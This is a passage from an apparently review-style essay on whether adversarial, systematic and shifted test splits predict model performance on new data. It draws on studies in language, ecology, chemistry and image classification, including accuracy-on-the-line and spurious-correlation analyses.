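Their data sets pair strings of four letters with grids of sixteen cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells, so there are sixteen examples in all. A program that has worked this out needs eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Each rule links one letter to four cells, which makes 8 × 5 = 40 entries. A program that merely lists the examples needs 16 × 20 = 320. If L is the number of entries a program uses, plus 20 for every example it gets wrong, the score is

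100 × (320 − L) / 280

which runs from 0 for a bare list to 100 for the shortest correct description.

OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a square block, 27 when it controlled a column and less than 1 when it controlled four cells scattered at random. With the scattered cells, its programs were nearly always correct, but they were lists. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, scored 0 in all four cases.

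The method shows how a model describes the data, which a test score does not. It is less successful at removing the influence of earlier experience. All four layouts have the same structure and the same shortest description, but the scores differ enormously depending on how natural the layout is. A pretrained model's training data includes many things arranged in rows. The method also doesn't test the model on new examples, because the model sees every example.

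In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) propose still testing on unseen cases, but creating them at the time of testing. Models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand now train on the same public archives that supply the test sets, so a low error may reflect memorization. Private test sets and cut-off dates help only until someone releases the data. They therefore suggest altering an existing record with an explicit operation of adjustable size and duration, such as a surge in demand during which some sensors fail. Even a model that has memorized the original record would then be tested on data it has not seen.

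Their position paper presents an argument and a design but does not test whether such cases predict failures in use. Someone would also have to decide the correct forecast for an event that never happened. This is simple when only a sensor fails, because the true demand stays the same, but much harder when the event would have changed demand itself. Once the operations are public, developers can also use them to generate as much training data as they like. The test would then still contain numbers that were not in the training data, but they would come from a kind of event that was.

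## How are adversarial splits made, and do they forecast performance on new data?

SCAN and COGS use hand-picked gaps between training and test data, but in adversarial testing a search procedure or a model's mistakes determine which cases go into the test. The word "adversarial" covers three practices. Adversarial splitting searches for a division of an existing data set that makes the test hard. Adversarial filtering removes items that are easy for a model. In adversarial data collection, people write new items that a particular model gets wrong.

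All three practices lower scores. Random splits often give higher scores than the model will achieve on new data, so a lower score may be closer to the truth, but it may also be too low.

### Filtering and writing items against a model

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a filter called AFLite to build a test of common-sense reasoning. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) explained why it works and applied it to other data sets. A language model trains on a small part of the data and then turns each remaining item into a list of numbers. The filter repeatedly splits these items at random, trains a simple classifier on one part, and uses it to predict the answers in the other. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions for that item that were right. The filter deletes the highest-scoring items above a threshold and starts again with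 the rest. It stops when few items exceed the threshold or the data set reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied adversarial filtering to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Filtering removed most of the pairs, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, although people still did well. The researchers filtered the training and test data in the same way, so the test became harder without becoming less like the training data.

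ANLI, a set of sentence pairs for the same task, is an example of adversarial data collection. Its writers learned immediately whether a model had judged each pair correctly, and they had an incentive to write pairs that it got wrong.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined both practices. They filtered only the test data, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary and removing the items that were easy for it. On one collection of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing gets about a third right. With the scores so close together, the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. Models built on the same base as the adversary lost the most. The filter also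 kept a disproportionate number of items whose labels people disagreed on. On ANLI and a similar set of questions, they again found signs that the adversary did worse than other models.

A score on a filtered test is therefore a poor forecast of performance on new data. New sentence pairs will include the easy ones that the filter deletes, and the score also depends on which model the researchers chose as the adversary.

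### Searching for a hard split

An adversarial split keeps every item and changes only whether it is used for training or testing. Søgaard and colleagues made such splits in their reply to Gorman and Bedrick, who had recommended random ones. They aimed to maximize the Wasserstein distance between the training and test data, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share of the data takes more work the further it goes. Suppose half the fruit wholesaler's training photographs show two pieces of fruit and half show four, while half the test photographs show six and half show eight. Moving each half by four pieces takes the least work, so the distance is 4. If both sets had the same mix, it would be 0.

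Trying every split is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose just 10 test sentences out of 100. Søgaard and colleagues point out that finding the worst split is NP-hard, which means no known method always finds it in a reasonable time when the data set is large.

They therefore used an approximation. They described each sentence by numerical features and stored the sentences in a ball tree, an index that groups similar items so that a search for neighbours doesn't have to compare every pair. They picked a random sentence as a centre and used its k nearest neighbours, measured by Wasserstein distance, as the test set. The other sentences were available for training and tuning. They averaged the results over five runs, each with a new random centre.

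Each test set is a clump of similar sentences that the model has not trained on, but it is not necessarily the worst clump. If the centre lies in a crowded part of the data, similar training sentences will surround the test set. Averaging over five random centres gives the score for a typical clump. The search also does not use the model's errors, so a test set far from the training data can still be easy.

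### Seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues compared these splits with new samples of text that users would expect the same model to handle. For example, they trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on articles from the news agency Xinhua, and they tested an emoji predictor on tweets from the day after its training data ended. They also made length-based splits by putting the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set.

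Most of the scores give the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removes:

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the model's performance and b is the baseline's. The baseline is random guessing, except for headline writing, where it copies the input sentence. In the last row of the table, the model estimates how much editing a machine translation needs. That score is the size of the model's error, so higher is worse.

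| Task | Standard | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emoji | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
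| Sorting news by genre | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks, and standard splits did so for all five tasks that have them. The largest difference was in detecting swapped words, where the model removed 81% of the baseline's errors on random splits but only 45% on new samples. If guessing gets half the answers right, those figures correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 73%.

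Adversarial splits came closest on average to performance on the new samples, with a mean squared difference of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.030 for random ones. But adversarial splits overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks, and length-based splits did so on five.

The averages depend heavily on two tasks, word classification and swapped words. Both test what BERT, a language model from Google, encodes about a sentence, and they use the same two collections of books, one for the splits and one for the new samples. On the other five tasks, the mean squared difference, calculated from the table, is about 0.004 for adversarial splits, 0.005 for random ones and 0.009 for length-based ones, so adversarial splits were only slightly better than random ones and length-based splits were the worst. On the emoji task, the adversarial score was worse than guessing,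 but the model did almost as well on new tweets as on the random split. The longest tweets were easier than average.

The study gives stronger evidence against random splits than for adversarial ones. Random splits also ranked two versions of a tagger in the opposite order from the new sample. Removing the tagger's final layer, which helps make neighbouring tags consistent, lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952. On the new sample, the version without the layer scored higher, at 0.930 against 0.927.

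Some of the loss on new samples comes from the passage of time. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline-writing model on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on news from 2004. Scores were based on the pairs of adjacent words that a model's headline shared with the real one. The model trained on older news scored 0.161, and the model trained on newer news scored 0.208. Copying the input sentence scored 0.110, so training on news five years older removed about half of the advantage over copying. One cause was that newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S.", while the model trained on older news kept the full stops.

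Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets. If that is impossible, they prefer several biased splits to several random ones.

### Dividing words in nineteen languages

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, reached a different conclusion. They compared four kinds of model on morphological segmentation, which means dividing a word into its meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". The study covered 19 languages from ten families, including ten that are indigenous or endangered.

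For each language, they first set aside 10% to 50% of the words as "new" data, then divided the rest into training and test sets, using random splits in some runs and adversarial splits in others. They trained a model and compared its score on the test set with its score on the new data. They did all this twice, once with new data drawn at random and once with new data that an adversarial split had made as different as possible from the rest.

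When the new data were a random draw, random splits predicted the average score of every model to two decimal places. The best model scored 0.80 on both the test set and the new data. Adversarial splits gave scores that were too low, by 0.03 to 0.08 depending on the model. When the new data were an adversarial draw, both kinds of split gave scores that were too high, random ones by 0.15 on average and adversarial ones by 0.09.

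Part of that 0.09 arises because an adversarial split removes a whole region of the data from training, which leaves a weaker model. After the test, a developer would usually train the final model on data that include the missing region. In the experiment with adversarially drawn new data, the best model scored 0.67 on the adversarial test set, and the same kind of model trained on a random selection of words scored 0.65 on the new data. For the other three models, the difference was 0.03. The adversarial score was therefore a good forecast of how the better-trained model would perform on the new data.

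Liu and Dorr nevertheless favour random splits for this task because models trained on them scored higher on the new data and the ranking of the models was more stable. The higher scores are relevant to how to train a model, not to how to predict its performance, and the differences in ranking stability are small. When the new data were drawn at random, the ranking on the test set matched the ranking on the new data in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial splits. When the new data were drawn adversarially, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%.

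The perfect forecasts from random splits are also expected. If researchers draw both the test set and the "new" data at random from one list of words, the average scores on the two sets will differ only by chance. Liu and Dorr took their new data from the original data set because they had no words from other kinds of text for these languages. Søgaard and colleagues used text from other newspapers, other books and later dates.

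The two studies are therefore compatible. A split forecasts performance well when its test cases differ from its training cases about as much as the new data will differ from the final model's training data. Random splits do this if the new data come from the same source. If the new data come from a different source, a split that deliberately makes test cases differ from training cases may forecast better, but too large a difference makes the forecast too pessimistic.

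### Matching the split to its purpose

Ecologists have had the same dispute over maps. They measure something such as forest biomass at some locations, train a model on climate and satellite data for those locations, and use it to fill in the rest of the map. A random split often puts test locations right next to training locations. Some ecologists therefore withhold whole blocks of land, while others object that this makes the test harder than the real task. The two kinds of split can give very different scores. For a world map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, one study obtained an R² of 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones.

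Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, used a simulated map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. Because they knew the correct value everywhere, they could calculate each model's true error. When training locations were scattered at random, random splits estimated this error well and block splits overestimated it. When the locations were clustered, random splits underestimated it.

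They recommend making the split resemble the prediction task for the map. One such method measures how far each place on the map lies from the nearest training location, then chooses a split in which the test locations are about as far from theirs. This gave reliable estimates of performance whether the training locations were scattered, unevenly spread or clustered.

The method failed when the model had to map an entirely separate region. All the splits then underestimated the error, including the matched one, which had come closer to the right distances than the random split. A new region may have conditions missing from the training data, so the model may never have learned how biomass behaves there. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise using the estimate only for places whose conditions resemble those in the training data. When they left out the other places, the estimates were closer to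 the true error.

### Chemical compounds tested later

Chemistry offers a more realistic check because drug companies keep testing new compounds. *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance* (Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira, 2026) used 15 data sets from the drug company Merck, each with about 2,000 to 50,000 compounds. It split the compounds Merck had tested earlier in 15 different ways and compared the resulting scores with performance on compounds tested later. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the compounds in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance.

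In the median case, every method overestimated the correlation. The most accurate ones grouped similar compounds into ten clusters and kept each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This closely resembles Søgaard and colleagues' use of clumps of neighbouring sentences. The two best versions overestimated the correlation by about 0.02. Methods that picked the most dissimilar compounds for the test set overestimated it by about 0.11. The worst method, which spreads the training compounds evenly over the range and tests on the ones in between, overestimated it by about 0.22.

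The test sets of "most dissimilar" compounds seem to have been so easy because they were much closer to their training data than the later compounds were, by a measure that compares whole sets. By the same measure, the clusters were about as far from the training data as the later compounds, or further. This supports the idea of matching distances, and it shows that a method designed to maximize dissimilarity may not produce a test set that is unlike the training data as a whole.

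Even the best methods were unreliable for individual data sets. Their estimates were off by more than 0.10 on 7 of the 15, some too high and some too low, so the small median error partly reflects errors that cancel out. All the data also come from one company, whose chemists decided which compounds to test next.

Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira also used each split to choose among five types of model. The split with the worst forecasts was among the best for picking the model that did best on later compounds, and one of the two with the best forecasts was the worst for this. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, but an inflated score can still rank models correctly, as Recht and colleagues had found with photographs.

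Other chemists have found different amounts of bias. According to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), Sheridan found in early work that splits with very dissimilar test compounds gave estimates that were too pessimistic. Splits by date gave the most realistic estimates, but most public data sets lack dates. Many chemists instead withhold all molecules that share a scaffold, the ring structure at their core. This test can be too easy. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* gives the example of benzene and pyridine, which count as different scaffolds although they differ by a single atom.

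*Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (2025) used a series of date splits to test models that predict the products of chemical reactions. Accuracy tended to fall as the test year moved further from the end of the training data. A test on reactions from one year after the training data ends is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy on reactions from five years after.

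Recent evidence from language also shows that random tests are too optimistic. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), detectors of malicious prompts reached an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary tests but 0.912 on separately collected data sets withheld entirely from training.

### Using later cases before their answers are known

Matching a split to its purpose requires some information about the later cases, but not necessarily their correct answers. For example, a drug company may have a list of the molecules it plans to screen long before it tests them. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to decide how strict a split should be.

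Their program links any two items that are closer than a chosen threshold, finds tightly linked groups, and puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A low threshold produces many small groups, and at zero the method becomes an ordinary random split. The program chooses the threshold that makes the distances between groups within the training data as similar as possible to the distances from groups of later cases to the training data.

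The researchers tested the idea on artificial peptides. They generated 15,000 sequences in 1,000 families for training and testing, and another 15,000 from other families to stand in for later cases. Under a random split, 98.4% of test sequences had a close relative in the training data, and the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.86 on the test set but only 0.74 on the later cases. With splits by group, the average difference between the test set and the later cases was no more than 0.006.

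This is a clean demonstration, but the researchers built the later cases from new families, the situation that splitting by group imitates. On eight real data sets, random splits again gave higher scores than splits by group. Those data sets have no later cases with known answers, so nobody could tell which scores were right.

The method can also indicate that no split is suitable. In BELKA, a 2024 drug-screening contest, every training molecule contained a triazine ring, but no molecule in one part of the test set did. None of the roughly 2,000 teams beat random predictions on that part. When Lavertu and colleagues ran their program on BELKA, no threshold made the two sets of distances similar. The best score was 0.98, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). They already knew the contest results, but the calculation doesn't use the answers, so the organizers could have run it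 before anyone trained a model.

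## Does success under one kind of shift predict success under another?

An evaluator may know too little about the cases a model will face later to choose a split that resembles them. A single demanding test would still be enough if a model that copes with one kind of shift had a general ability to cope with others. Models that do well on one held-out test should then do well on the next. Researchers have checked whether this happens by giving the same models many tests and comparing the results.

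### Six models on eighteen splits

For compositional splits, the most direct comparison comes from *The Validity of Evaluation Results*. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of four data sets: SCAN, COGS, and two collections of human-written questions to turn into database queries, GeoQuery and Spider. Four of the splits are random. The others withhold long outputs, certain patterns, or combinations chosen for high compound divergence. Two LSTMs and a Transformer learned from the training data alone. T5 and a similar language model, BART, are pretrained, and Neural-BTG has a design intended for compositional tasks. This selection shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the splits:

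| Model | SCAN, "jump" in combinations | COGS, all gaps | GeoQuery, maximum divergence | Spider, long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 95.0 | 82.9 | 54.1 | 35.4 |
| BART | 0.4 | 78.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 56.1 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| LSTM, one direction | 0.4 | 21.3 | 35.8 | 12.7 |
| LSTM, both directions | 0.0 | 14.8 | 37.1 | 14.0 |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.9 | 14.0 |

T5 came first on all four, but BART was second on COGS and GeoQuery and last on Spider's long outputs. CGPS is an extreme case of this inconsistency, since it nearly solved the "jump" split but failed on CFQ.

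The researchers measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both splits rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ over all pairs of splits was 0.22, so two splits ranked about 61% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is random, because retraining the models on one split with new random seeds gave an average τ of 0.76 rather than 1. Still, only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement.

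Splits that withhold the same kind of thing agreed slightly less across data sets (average τ of 0.32) than different splits of the same data did (0.38). For splits that withhold long outputs, the average across data sets was 0.16, and between GeoQuery and SCAN it was −0.09. Whether a model handles longer outputs therefore depends partly on the data set.

Splits of human-written data agreed best with one another, at 0.54, compared with 0.22 among generated data sets and 0.19 between the two groups. With two data sets in each group, it is hard to know whether human authorship made the difference. The choice of words also affected the ranking. When words in SCAN's "turn left" split were replaced with invented strings, the old and new versions agreed at only 0.23 to 0.29.

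These figures are rough, because six models make only 15 pairs and the ranking of five models that all score below 0.5% on "jump" means very little. But low scores don't seem to explain the general pattern, since the researchers found practically no relation between how difficult two splits were and how well the splits agreed.

Several of the highest agreements were between a random split and a compositional one. GeoQuery's random split, for example, had an agreement of 0.84 with the Spider split that withholds whole query patterns, and it predicted the ranking on that split better than most compositional tests did. This suggests that some of the agreement between shifted tests comes from ordinary skill at the task.

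### Removing the effect of ordinary performance

Suppose the fruit wholesaler tests many models on photographs taken in dim light and on photographs of crowded bowls, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80. This looks like evidence of a general ability to handle unfamiliar photographs. But models that are better at recognizing fruit in ordinary photographs will probably do better on both tests. The partial correlation is what remains after removing that influence:

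r(A,B without O) = ( r(A,B) − r(A,O) × r(B,O) ) / √( (1 − r(A,O)²) × (1 − r(B,O)²) )

where A and B are the shifted tests, O is the ordinary test and r is the correlation between two sets of scores. If the dim-light scores correlate at 0.90 with the ordinary ones and the crowded-bowl scores at 0.85, the numerator is 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035. The denominator is √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, so the partial correlation is about 0.15. Among models with the same ordinary accuracy, the dim-light score would hardly help to predict the crowded-bowl score.

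Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, applied this idea to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each of seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 sentence pairs from either SNLI or a similar collection, MNLI. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on the training collection's own test set and on seven other collections.

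For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from in-distribution accuracy at the same point in training. The residual is the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, and the partial correlation of two tests is the correlation between their residuals. (With a straight line instead of a curve, this is the formula above.) Following a single model through training also keeps its size and pretraining constant, which comparing different models does not.

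They found no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a clearly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models, and it made no systematic difference whether training used SNLI or MNLI. The final accuracies of the largest model in each family, after training on SNLI, also show how uneven success can be:

| Test collection | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
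|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI, many genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail, from science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE, general | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS, built to defeat simple rules of thumb | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI, what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS, paraphrases with scrambled words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

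Random guessing scores 50%. OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so someone who tested on only one of these datasets would prefer a different model depending on which they chose.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than this table. OPT was close to guessing on three of the seven collections, so the residuals there must be mostly noise, which cannot correlate consistently with anything. The study also covers only one task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the test collections were in the models' pretraining data.

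A shifted test with a low partial correlation can still be useful as a forecast. In the invented example, the dim-light score alone predicts the crowded-bowl score well, with a correlation of 0.80, but it adds little for an evaluator who already has the ordinary score.

### Accuracy on the line

For many image tasks, a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts its accuracy on shifted data very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The close relationship that Recht and colleagues had found on their remade test sets also held for much larger shifts, such as photographs from a different source and satellite images from later years.

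The points form a straight line after a probit transform (Φ⁻¹), which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, a line fitted the results of CIFAR-10 models on four other photograph collections with an R² of at least 0.99, and the satellite image results with an R² of 0.98. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training data, fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, more data from the same source or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

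The models did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, with a flat boundary drawn by the model. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

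with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 80% accuracy on the old data gets about 72% on the new, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction the model uses.

The theory depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the models. The relationship can break down if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. It can also break down when the clouds are not round and the shift changes their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise added independently to each pixel gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave 0.93.

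They found other exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer, the shifted test uses slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. For photographs of wild animals, pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed different lines relating accuracy on familiar cameras to accuracy on new ones.

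Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested many more shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They trained over 31,000 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and compared them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted image sets. On many pairs, shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy along a clear line. On many others, models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy did very differently on the shifted set, every model failed on it, or the two accuracies were unrelated. Shifted accuracy never showed a falling trend as ordinary accuracy rose, so they still recommend aiming for high ordinary accuracy.

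Where shifted accuracy does rise with in-distribution accuracy, that relationship can explain advantages that look like a separate kind of robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradual changes to the pictures, found that larger models lost less accuracy. Within one family of models, the larger ones did better on the changed pictures because they were more accurate on ordinary ones. The partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, was −0.36.

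### When higher accuracy predicts lower accuracy

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, did find falling lines for some existing data sets when they compared a more varied selection of models. They point out that studies often use in-distribution accuracy to choose which models to examine. Where the line falls, this discards the models that do best on shifted data, so the researchers never learn that those models exist.

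Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced the reversal deliberately. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify handwritten digits as less than 5 or not. They gave some training images the wrong label and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. Training continued until every network reproduced all its training labels, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the shifted test when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

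More than 400 networks trained on satellite images showed the same reversal. The misleading clue was the region of the world, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of one half, which is a lot of noise. The line rose again when they removed the wrong labels. It also rose, less steadily, when they kept the wrong labels but stopped training before the networks had memorized them. The reversal seems to need misleading clues, wrong labels and memorization together.

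To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to find something that distinguishes that example from correctly labelled ones. It ends up using many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the right answer. A shift that changes those features can then overturn its predictions. For a simple linear model, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the chance of misclassifying a given case after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

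Γ = m × (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here m is the number of nuisance features the model uses, and their weights lie between τ and M in absolute value. C is the largest margin by which the model assigns any case to its class, γ is how strongly the shift pushes against the weights on average, and σ is how much the shift varies. The result requires C to be at most τγm. If τ, M and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 5, a model that uses 20 nuisance features misclassifies the case at least 46% of the time. A model that uses 100 misclassifies it more than 99.9% of the time.

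More training data does not necessarily improve accuracy after a shift. In simulations with a fixed share of wrong labels, enlarging the training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, because there were more wrong labels to memorize.

### Tests that leave a shortcut intact

Misleading clues can reverse the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a rising line more often means that the benchmark didn't test for reliance on such clues than that models don't rely on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the argument with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one collection already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but it will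 then miss untreated patients.

Suppose the shifted test uses X-rays from a second hospital, where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes. A model that relies more on the tube gains accuracy at both hospitals, so the two accuracies rise together. This stops only if the shift breaks the link between tube and diagnosis so badly that relying on the tube lowers accuracy at the second hospital. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived exact conditions for this and checked widely used collections of shifted data. In most, the two accuracies still rose together, so by this standard these collections are poor tests of reliance on misleading clues. The researchers suggest looking for events that break such links naturally, such as a pandemic.

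The argument is sound for that purpose, but the criticized tests can still be useful. If the model will be used at the second hospital, the hospital's managers need to know its accuracy there. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a test is good, either. Miller and colleagues found that scores on shifted data also scatter more when a test set consists of many variants of a few images, which may explain some of the variation on the tissue slides.

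A rising line can also conceal a falling one within the same test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches a shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

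| Shifted test set | Cases in all | Cases in the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Animals photographed at another site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset, which contained 77% of them. The positive trend must therefore come entirely from the other 23%.

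A search through so many cases could find such a subset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers selected the cases using one group of models and calculated the correlation on another. The effect was weaker but persisted when the two groups had entirely different designs. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. It is less clear what the cases have in common. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs made up 68% of the X-ray subset, only slightly more than their 61% share of the full set.

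The researchers also selected the test cases furthest from the training data in another model's internal representation. The correlation on these cases was often positive, and sometimes more strongly positive than on a random selection. Adversarial splits that maximize distance may therefore miss this kind of failure, because a case can be far from the training data and still contain the misleading clue.

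### What a battery of shifts adds

Wenzel and colleagues provide the best evidence for testing on several shifts. They asked which measurements best predict accuracy on a given shifted set. Among measurements that need only the original data, ordinary accuracy predicted best, and accuracy on artificially damaged versions of the same images added little to it. But average accuracy on the other shifted sets for the same task was a better predictor, and added significant information beyond ordinary accuracy. For example, someone who wants to know how networks trained on photographs will handle sketches would benefit from also testing them on paintings and cartoons.

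This may seem to conflict with the erratic partial correlations in Boglioni and colleagues' study. But those compare one test with one other test, at different moments in the training of a single model, while Wenzel and colleagues compared many networks and averaged over several tests. Averaging helps because the peculiarities of individual tests partly cancel out. Suppose that, after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy, every two shifted tests correlate at r. The average of k such tests then correlates with one further test at

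r / √( (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k )

In the fruit example, the correlation between one test and the next is 0.15. Combining seven tests raises the correlation with the next test to 0.29, and no number of tests can raise it above √0.15, or about 0.39. This calculation assumes that the new shift resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble one another. A later section examines whether that assumption is justified.

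The variety of the shifts matters more than their number. Wenzel and colleagues used 17 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, but the resulting scores behaved much like ordinary accuracy. A battery of tests is also most informative when evaluators report each score separately. An average over SciTail and PAWS would put the largest OPT and OLMo2 models within two points of each other and hide that each fails on the dataset where the other does fairly well.

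Even a varied set of tests covers only the differences its designers included. In all of Wenzel and colleagues' shifts, the categories stayed the same and only the pictures changed, so none tested how a network handles an object that the labels don't cover, such as a wax pear.

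## Can designers build a test of a kind of novelty they did not foresee?

The fruit wholesaler's staff could add photographs of wax pears to the test only after somebody had thought of wax pears, which would then no longer be unforeseen. For the same reason, a split that designers specify by hand is unlikely to contain a kind of novelty they did not foresee. This argument is weaker when other people, later events or a search program supply the cases.

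### The argument, step by step

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, give a formal statement of how to make a systematic split. They work with recordings of road traffic, which developers use to train programs that predict where cars and pedestrians will go next. Let S be the set of recorded scenes. A characterization function c gives each scene a description, and a splitting function f assigns each description to one side of the split:

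c : S → E

f : E → {seen, unseen}

Here E is the set of possible descriptions. Models train on the seen scenes and are tested on the unseen ones. Other systematic splits fit the same pattern. In the wholesaler's test on red pears, c records the fruit's colour and kind, and f withholds "red, pear". In SCAN's test on long outputs, c counts the actions, and f withholds every count above 22.

The argument then runs as follows:

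1. To build a systematic split, designers need a function that describes each case and a rule that withholds some of the descriptions.
2. When they choose the function, they choose the axis of variation.
3. To score the withheld cases, they need to know the right answers.
4. They have therefore foreseen the kind of novelty in the test, even if they have never looked at the individual cases.

Navarro and colleagues' splits illustrate the first two steps. For one split, they counted the road users in each scene that have no influence on the car of interest, and withheld the 15% of scenes with the most. For another, they scored each scene by how much danger the car has to anticipate, and withheld the top 15%. For the last, they compared road layouts and withheld the unusual ones. They could have applied their method to any axis, but chose ones that "prior research has deemed relevant".

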